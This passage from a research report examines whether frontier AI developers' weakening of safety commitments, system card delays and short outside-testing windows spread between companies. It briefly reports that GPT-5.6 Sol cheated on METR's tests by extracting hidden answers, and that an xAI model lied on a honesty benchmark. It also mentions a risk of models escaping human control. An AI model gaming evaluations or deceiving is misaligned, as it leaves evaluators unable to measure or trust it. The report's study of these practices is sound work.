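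Even with perfect information, the added risk depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, the added risk stays small only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Bad health advice does more damage the more people receive it, so a second careless company adds to the total. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%.

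Williams and colleagues expect erosion to take one of two forms. One company could abandon its safeguards and trigger sudden cuts at others, or many small cuts could add up even though each looks harmless. The sudden form would be much easier to detect, since several frameworks or safeguards would change within weeks of one event.

The frameworks report no case of a developer using its clause for relaxing safeguards when a rival does. As late as July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it fears, where one developer pauses for safety while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause, so researchers could look for an announcement. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made no such promise. Developers also have a legal reason to relax safeguards quietly. If a company recognises a danger, guards against it and then relaxes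 its safeguards because a rival did, it gives any future plaintiff evidence that it foresaw the harm.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the clearest case of a developer citing its rivals as a reason to loosen a commitment. Anthropic had described the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became too capable for the security around it, Anthropic would pause the training until the security was adequate. By default this commitment applied whatever other developers did, although the competitor clause of October 2024 still let Anthropic lower the safeguards it required.

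Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. The plans include keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, logging all critical development work, and publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that can automate research, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by a powerful state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

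An appendix states how Anthropic will respond to competitors. Most of it concerns "highly capable" models, which at that point meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
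- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The last two items describe a positive β in the stricter direction, which the earlier clauses did not. The appendix contains no commitment for the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards. That case may be the usual one in a tight race, and it is where keeping the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

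The rewrite also replaced the competitor clause with a procedure. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals would create the risk anyway, its Risk Report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and how this affected the decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. A future response to a rival with weaker safeguards should therefore leave a dated record, although Anthropic can redact parts of it.

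In the policy, Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point to *Time*, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

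In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on other causes. Its models had come close to the old thresholds, but the available tests could not show whether they had crossed them, so the case for asking others to act was weak. The political climate had turned against regulation. The safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and said it would probably need government help.

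The difference affects whether Anthropic's rewrite counts as contagion. Anthropic pointed to rivals that had never made an equally strong promise and to a race it expected to get worse, not to a rival that had recently become laxer. A response to the level of rivals' safety is consistent with a positive β, but it can't explain why Anthropic acted in February 2026 and not a year earlier. The ambiguous tests, the politics and the approach of more dangerous capabilities explain the timing better, and other developers faced all of them too.

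Critics saw a company giving in to competition. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," said Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, also objected to how Anthropic had divided its promises between two documents. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where Anthropic could drop them more freely. Gallagher predicts that if the most safety-conscious company treats the law this way, "the rest of the industry will follow".

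Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, had expected some people to be upset. On the day of the release, he argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The 2023 and 2024 clauses partly support him. A commenter discussing the piece on the forum LessWrong quoted an earlier statement that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it strange to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Karnofsky also argued that the old policy had bad effects inside the company. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous pause. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

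Anthropic addressed one complaint by changing the policy's wording. Its version history (2026) records that version 3.1, of 2 April, made it clearer that the company can pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same introduction about rivals and the same three commitments, and it includes a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover. Under its new definition, AI is "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

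### Counting the changes in every framework

Finding a pattern requires comparing revisions by more than one company. For *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. The 43 files included some that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions, and Zhu compared each of these versions with the next, which gave him twelve revisions to study.

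Zhu tracked commitments, meaning any statement that binds the developer to a practice, from "must" down to "may". He looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. He also recorded new commitments. He counted a change as material if it affected the scope of a commitment, its trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. For instance, changing "will" to "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. The twelve comparisons produced 710 entries.

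Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%; 95% confidence interval 70 to 80%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

| Revision | Date of new version | Material changes to existing commitments | Share weakened, removed or relocated | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 57 | 82% | 22 |
| xAI, first to second draft | February 2025 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
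| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 32 | 94% | 10 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 27 | 63% | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 23 | 74% | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 | 4 | 25% | 5 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 13 | 69% | 8 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 60 | 93% | 26 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 24 | 46% | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 16 | 38% | 11 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 34 | 71% | 10 |
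| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 15 | 73% | 9 |

The exceptions are the revisions by Meta and Google in April 2026 and a small one by xAI in December 2025. The result does not depend on any one company, since the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever one is left out.

The 75% leaves out the 173 new commitments and does not measure how much weaker the frameworks became. If we count the new commitments as strengthening, the weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up 48% of all material changes. Which figure is more informative depends on what companies added and removed, because each commitment counts as one entry regardless of its importance. A new promise to publish a report, for example, does not make up for a lost promise to stop training. Zhu's rules also classify a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and laxer in another. Without those mixed cases,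 the 75% falls to 70%.

Developers often did not tell readers what they had changed. Across the eight revisions that came with any explanation, 64% of material changes were silent on a strict definition, which counts a change as silent unless the developer's explanation shows both which commitment changed and in which direction. On a lenient definition, where naming the general type of commitment is enough, 30% were silent. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings on the strict definition (70% compared with 52%), but the rates were almost equal on the lenient one. A study of contagion should therefore take its dates from the texts, not from announcements. A rival that reads only announcements will also miss many of the changes it could respond to.

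Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model from Anthropic coded them first. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of 45 from the rest, changing one of the 45. Later he had the model repeat all the coding three times and re-examined every entry on which a run disagreed with him. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Their agreement with his final codes was 0.92 for the direction of change, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was only about 0.6 for whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions.

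Studying contagion mostly requires the direction of the changes, which is the more reliable part of the judgements. Models from one family could still agree because they share mistakes, and they were applying rules that Zhu wrote. The two other models classed 78% and 77% of the changes in the sample as weakening, compared with his 85%. Anthropic's models were judging Anthropic and its rivals, which could have biased the results, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's own framework has one of the highest weakening shares in the table.

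### The pledge to pause

Totals like these mix important promises with trivial ones. A better test of whether practices spread would track one commitment across every company's framework, and the obvious choice is the pledge to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated such pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, but readers can check the conclusion by comparing the texts of the frameworks.

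Axios gives no dates. The framework versions supply these:

| Date | Developer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | A promise to pause when safeguards fall behind becomes a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards may fall if a rival's are weaker |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Comparison with competitors' models may influence release decisions |
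| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | A firm promise to delay applies only if Anthropic leads or its competitors are also safe |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta | The rule for high-risk models goes from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

The dates are more certain for Anthropic and Meta than for the other two. OpenAI has revised its framework only once under a new version number, so any change to the pledge almost certainly dates from April 2025. Google has revised its framework three times, and the reviewers may have meant a different revision. GovAI and Zhu also disagree about when Google began to take competitors into account. Williams and colleagues date this to February 2025, when Google wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on other organisations. Zhu finds no provision on marginal risk relative to competitors until September 2025. Both may be right, because Google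 deleted the February line when it added the September provision.

Meta's change is milder than it sounds. Staff were already supposed to reduce high risks to a moderate level under the old rule, and Meta still forbids external release without strong evidence that safeguards have done so. Zhu codes the change as a weakening that is also stricter in some respects. Unlike some other developers, Meta disclosed the change in its change log.

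The apparent direction of influence between developers depends on how a researcher codes one paragraph of Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic's October 2024 revision counts as loosening its pledge, Anthropic moved first and the others followed. But Anthropic described that revision as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training. On Anthropic's reading, the pledge survived until February 2026, by which time OpenAI and Google had already loosened theirs, so Anthropic followed them.

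A company can change its wording only when it issues a new version, so a revision may come some time after the decision behind it. Meta, for example, may have decided to soften its rule in the summer of 2025 and waited for the next version. A fairer test would treat each revision as one observation and compare how often companies weaken the pledge in revisions that follow a close rival's weakening and in those that don't. But every revision by another company after October 2024 follows Anthropic's, which leaves nothing to compare. We could count a rival's change only for a limited time, such as six months, but the result would depend on the exact limit. OpenAI's revision came 182 days after Anthropic's, so it would count as a possible response under a 185-day limit but as independent under a 180-day one.

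The other commitments in the same document can help with this problem. If Meta softened its pause rule because Anthropic had just done so, Meta should have been more likely to weaken the commitments that Anthropic had recently weakened than those Anthropic had left alone. General pressure inside Meta would affect both groups, so comparing them within one revision would remove much of its effect. Zhu has released the coding sheet, which makes the comparison feasible. The comparison would not rule out a cause that affects one type of commitment at every developer, such as new evidence that a particular test doesn't work.

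Gallagher's prediction that the industry would follow Anthropic can now be roughly checked. Meta published its new framework 42 days after Anthropic's version 3.0, and Google published its own ten days after Meta. If weaker commitments were spreading rapidly, they should have appeared in both. Yet apart from xAI's four-change revision of December 2025, these two revisions have the lowest shares of weakening changes in the corpus, and Meta added 57 commitments. The evidence is thin, because both companies may have finished most of the drafting before February, and Meta did loosen the rule most relevant here. xAI and Naver mostly weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks in the summer, but xAI had been doing that since early 2025.

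### Why did so many companies weaken their commitments?

The breadth of the pattern is weaker evidence for contagion than it may seem, because anything that made old promises harder for every developer to keep would also produce it. Companies wrote most of these promises before they had models dangerous enough to trigger them. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it reached the next level of capability without adequate safeguards, which required no sacrifice while that level was far away. By 2026 several developers were close to such thresholds, and the promise had become harder for all of them to keep.

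Developers found some of their safety commitments inconvenient even without pressure from a rival. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and that xAI argued the rule didn't apply to a model for programmers. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk.

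New laws could also have led companies to promise less, but Zhu's figures offer little support for this. The weakening share was 78% in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, although companies may have started adjusting before the law took effect.

If competition were the main cause, the weakening should be concentrated among the closest rivals. Among revisions with more than one change, those by OpenAI and Anthropic do have the highest shares of weakening changes. But Naver, a South Korean internet company that is not a close competitor of either, weakened 73% of the commitments it changed, almost exactly the overall figure, which suggests a cause common to all the developers. Naver's figure is weak evidence, though, because it is based on fifteen changes and the company's 2024 framework is public only as an English summary.

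A move toward stricter practice now provides a new date from which to measure spread. Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The threshold appears to be the one that defines "highly capable" models, so the appendix on competitors may now apply. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to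 hold it back.

Anthropic may have paused because it believes it has a clear lead, in which case it was responding to its rivals' position, or it may have used its general freedom to pause. Either way, the other developers have now seen a close competitor publicly show restraint. Any written response should appear in the next versions of their frameworks.

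## What do the timing of system cards and the length of outside tests show?

A developer may go a year without revising its safety framework, but most release several models in that time, and each release provides new evidence of what the company did. Two useful measures are how long after a model's release its system card is published and how long outside evaluators have to test the model. Both are measured in days, so they are easier to compare across companies than the wording of promises, but both depend heavily on how a researcher counts those days.

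### When the clock starts and stops

Companies often release a model in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers "in the coming days". The system card came out the same day, so its lag behind release is zero if the first stage counts as release and slightly negative if the second does.

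For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the choice matters much more. People could use the model from 25 March 2025, but Google called it experimental, then a preview, and did not declare it generally available until 17 June. Google published the first card on 16 April. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined a later version of the card, which it dates to 27 June. Google was anywhere from 62 days early to 94 days late, depending on which release date and which version of the card are used.

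The best starting date is the first day ordinary customers can use the model, whatever the company calls the release, because misuse becomes possible then. If selected partners get the model earlier, researchers should record that date too. A card should count as published once the public can read safety test results for that particular model. Later additions need their own dates. For example, the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on 22 September the company added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If appendices didn't count, OpenAI would seem to have stopped publishing cards for smaller models, when it had only moved them into another model's card.

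These rules produce the following lags.

| Model | First access | First card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| xAI Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None found by July 2025 | – |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
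| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | – |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Same day | 0 |
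| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day | 0 |

California's SB 53 should have cut lags to zero from January 2026. The 2026 rows fit this, except for GPT-5.4 Pro, but they are all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which usually published on time before the law. The law could have made a more visible difference at Google and xAI, which had lags of 22 and 42 days in 2025.

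A lag of zero also doesn't measure what is in the card. In a comparison from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted 36 pages on severe risks in the Claude 4 card, 16 in the o3 card and one in the Llama 4 card, which gave no numerical results. A longer card doesn't necessarily describe its tests better. Reed and colleagues checked how well three cards described their chemical and biological tests. The best-described test in the Claude card met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, while one in the much shorter o3 card met 11 of 20.

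### Cards that never appear

An average of the observed lags leaves out the worst cases, because a card that never appears has no lag to measure. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which includes the unfinished cases and treats the time observed so far as a minimum.

By 31 July 2025, ten of the models in the table had been released. Seven had system cards, which were published an average of 6.4 days after release. The other three still had none 164 days (Grok 3), 108 days (GPT-4.1) and 22 days (Grok 4) after release.

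The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, follows the share still waiting. Five of the ten models had a card on the first day, which leaves 0.5. On day 22, one of the five models still waiting (Gemini) got its card, so the share falls to 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4. Grok 4 then drops out of the calculation, because nobody yet knew what would happen to it after day 22. On day 23, one of the remaining three (Deep Research) got its card, and the share falls to 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. The average wait over the first 60 days is the area under this curve:

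22 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 37 × 0.27 ≈ 21 days

That is more than three times the simple average, and it was also more stable. When Grok 4's card appeared, the average of the observed lags rose from 6.4 to 10.9 days. The average wait over the first 60 days, counting the two models without cards as 60 days each, was 20.7 days, very close to the July estimate.

With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the share without a card after 23 days runs from zero to about 56%. The method also treats every missing card as one that might still arrive, but OpenAI said it would not publish one for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier. With more data, a better analysis would estimate separately how many models never get a card and how long cards take to appear for the others.

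Survival analysis could also include a rival's behaviour. Let h(t) be the chance that a missing card appears on day t, and r(t) the number of close rivals whose newest model has no card that day:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(θ·r(t))

Here h₀(t) is the daily chance that the card appears when no rival is late. If exp(θ) is 0.5, each extra late rival halves that chance. If laxer practice spread between developers, θ would be negative. But only three of the cards in the table arrived after the first day, far too few to estimate θ.

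### OpenAI's Pro models

OpenAI sells more expensive "Pro" versions of its main models, usually without a separate system card. Parv Mahajan and a co-author, in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), noticed this after accidentally running a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard model. The score was unexpectedly high, and they found no official safety result to compare it with. They judged GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, likely to be the best system in the world at several tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, but OpenAI's system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

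Commenters replied that a Pro model is probably the standard model with more computation, working through a problem several times and picking the best answer. They argued that the Pro version needs no tests of its own if the standard model is safe even when a hostile user builds such a system around it. Mahajan and the co-author accepted much of this and added a correction that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025. They still thought testers should measure the strongest system customers can buy.

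OpenAI's behaviour partly supports them. For GPT-5, it also ran its biology tests on the Pro version, because the standard model was near a danger threshold and extra computation could raise the score. According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tests Pro separately "in certain cases" when the added computation could materially change the risk. Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI to judge which cases qualify.

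A study of contagion can reasonably treat a Pro model as covered by the standard model's card and record separately whether anyone tested the Pro version. Counting each Pro model as a new missing card would record a single OpenAI policy as many separate lapses, and a rival's next late card would then look like a response to them.

### Spring 2025

Several system cards were late, thin or missing in the first half of 2025, and many observers saw a decline across developers. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, despite promising the White House in 2023 to publish reports for all major new models. They linked this to OpenAI's late card for Deep Research and Meta's brief one for Llama 4. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was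 "forthcoming", so the delay may have been only in the reporting.

If lateness spread between companies, one company's late system card should have made late cards more likely at its close rivals, starting with their next releases. Companies that had been punctual should have started publishing late, and on-time cards should have become rarer as the spring went on.

Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available without a system card on 5 February, three days after OpenAI released Deep Research without one. Google could hardly have seen OpenAI's lapse, concluded that it carried no penalty and changed its own plans in that time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a card 51 days after Deep Research, which fits the order expected if Google were following OpenAI, but Google had already released a model without a card by then. xAI released Grok 3 without a card on 17 February, but it had no habit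 of publishing detailed safety results that it could have dropped in response.

OpenAI's next lapse was GPT-4.1 on 14 April, 20 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro. That timing also fits contagion, but what OpenAI did over the next two days fits it less well. It published the framework with its competitor clause on 15 April and released o3 with a full card on 16 April. If Google's example had lowered OpenAI's standards in general, one would expect OpenAI to have skipped the card for o3 too, since that would have saved the most work.

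Anthropic fits the prediction worst. Its exposure was high because it competes closely with OpenAI and Google, but it published its system cards on the day of release in both February and May, and the May card ran to 122 pages. Lapses also did not become more common. In the table, two of the four models released before Gemini 2.5 Pro had late or missing cards, as did two of the five released after it, up to July.

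A common shock does not explain the pattern well either. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January, and in February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that pro-growth policies should come before safety. Both events affected every American developer, including those that kept publishing on time.

Companies' labels for their models fit the dates better. OpenAI and Google published system cards promptly for models they presented as finished flagships, but not for those they described as a new feature (Deep Research), "experimental" (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or outside the frontier (GPT-4.1). Each company may have come up with its exemption independently. If one learned from another that such a label was enough to avoid criticism, that would be contagion, but the evidence would be in internal discussions about what to call a model.

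### How long outside testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (Michael Chen, 2026) is the most complete public list of testing windows. An AI model did most of the research and Chen spot-checked it, but each entry quotes the system card or the tester's report. The table gives the entries with a usable testing window length and adds two later models.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Window |
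|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (card) or three weeks (METR) |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
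| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Length not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None before release |

The EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most tests. GPT-5 came closest, with METR getting access four weeks before release, though its evaluation took three. Most of the other testing windows were between a seventh and a half of that length. The code came out in July 2025, but the published windows did not lengthen that autumn, as they should have if the code had affected outside testing at once.

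Reported lengths of outside tests do not all measure the same thing. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days in its card and METR counted calendar weeks. Access can also begin well before useful work does, or end before the launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before release, but has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. Chen warns that the version tested may differ from the one customers get.

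Comparing one tester's access to one company over time removes some of these differences. METR's windows at OpenAI grew from about a week in February 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5 in August, then fell to two weeks for a smaller update, so they did not decline steadily. The UK institute's windows at Anthropic fell from about a week in autumn 2025 to three working days in February 2026. If β is positive, the two companies' windows should move in the same direction, with some delay. OpenAI's windows grew over six months, but Anthropic's did not visibly lengthen. Anthropic's shortest window did come after OpenAI's drop from three weeks to two, but such a small drop, for a smaller update, is an unlikely cause.

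Undisclosed testing windows are a bigger problem. Chen's list has one entry for Google ("a number of weeks" for a 2024 model) and none for Meta or xAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Google often mentions outside assessment without naming who did it. The paper adds that independent testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, so the undisclosed windows are probably not very long.

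It isn't clear which way the missing entries bias the sample. Developers have a reason to publicise long windows, while testers tend to mention time limits when explaining why their conclusions are weak. A change in these habits could create an apparent trend even if the windows themselves didn't change. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, half with 7-day windows and half with 21-day windows, so the true average is always 14 days. If the public learns of eight short windows and four long ones in the first year, the average of the known windows is 11.7 days. If it learns of four short and eight long the next year, that average rises to 16.3 days.

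Testing for governments makes this worse. President Trump's June order provides for government access of up to 30 days. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider allowing for that access in their release schedules. A 30-day window would be longer than any in the table. But the government's testing framework was still secret in September, so the longest outside tests of 2026 may be unknown to the public.

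Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a change in who tests a model can look like a cut in outside testing. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not give the UK institute the model before release, although comparable US organisations had access. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain why. Coding this as a testing window of zero days would be accurate only for the UK institute, not for outside testing as a whole.

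UK officials fear that other American companies will withhold major models from the UK institute, as Anthropic did. This would be one of the cleaner tests of whether practices spread, because the change is specific and the date Anthropic made it is known. If OpenAI and Google also withhold their next major models, the change will appear to have spread between developers. But the officials suspect that American companies are aligning themselves with the Trump administration, in which case the administration would be the common cause.

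### The *Financial Times* report

Much of the belief that testing has become shorter comes from one newspaper article. On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. The article relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months before its release in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* repeats the article's quote from a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

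Some complaints were about content. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had promised to build specially trained versions of its models to see how much they could help with biological weapons, for example. The newspaper found that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models. OpenAI had also tested checkpoints, versions saved before training is complete, and a former employee called this bad practice.

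OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they included people who did the testing. But the table shows that METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, so very short windows were not new in spring 2025. METR then had about three weeks with o3, the article's main concern, and began that work before the article appeared. The sources' account and these figures could both be true if OpenAI gave METR more time than other testers. Using GPT-4 as the baseline also makes OpenAI's earlier practice look generous. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's release, but the model's card does not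 say how long each expert had access.

The article is more useful on motive, because its sources said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This links a particular cut to competition, which the employees' petition of 2026 did not. But it doesn't show contagion, because a company can fall behind a rival that tests just as carefully but has more computing power or better researchers. To show contagion, the sources would have had to say OpenAI cut its tests because a rival had cut its own, or because the rival's lighter testing had let it launch sooner.

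### Do shorter tests have to be weaker?

OpenAI's point about automation needs an answer, because the length of the testing window is worth measuring only if it indicates the quality of the test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. However, longer windows take up more of the developer's staff time, may delay the release, and give the developer more time to change the model after the testers receive it.

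Their argument assumes a constant number of staff, so that a longer window means more hours of expert work. Automation weakens this assumption. Suppose a tester needs k working days to set up the tests and interpret the results, and can run n tests on each remaining day. A window of T days then allows n × (T − k) tests. With k = 3 and n = 10, the EU's 20 days allow 170 tests. If automation raises n to 100, a five-day window allows 200. A three-day window still allows none, because setup and interpretation take all three days. If automation also cuts k to one day, a three-day window also allows 200.

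The effect of a short window therefore depends mainly on how much human work remains. Familiar tests may need little. OpenAI, for example, describes running new rounds of automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its own attacking models, which can operate overnight. When a model behaves in an unfamiliar way, people have to work out what is happening and build a new experiment. Apollo faced this with Claude Opus 4.6. It expected that the experiments it wanted to run would take significant time, and it declined to give any formal assessment.

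More testing time does not always produce a reliable measurement. METR (2026) had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its private reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement. Extra days would have helped only if METR had used them to build tests that the model could not cheat on.

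Researchers could therefore record, alongside the length of each window, whether the tester reached a conclusion it was willing to endorse. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer was at least partly no, though only Apollo gave limited time as the reason. Repeated answers like these across several developers would be more worrying than shorter windows.

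## What can release dates show?

Release dates are the most complete part of the public record because every developer announces them, even those that never disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. If competition makes developers hurry, the dates should show that one company's launch brings forward its rivals' launches.

### Who leads, and for how long

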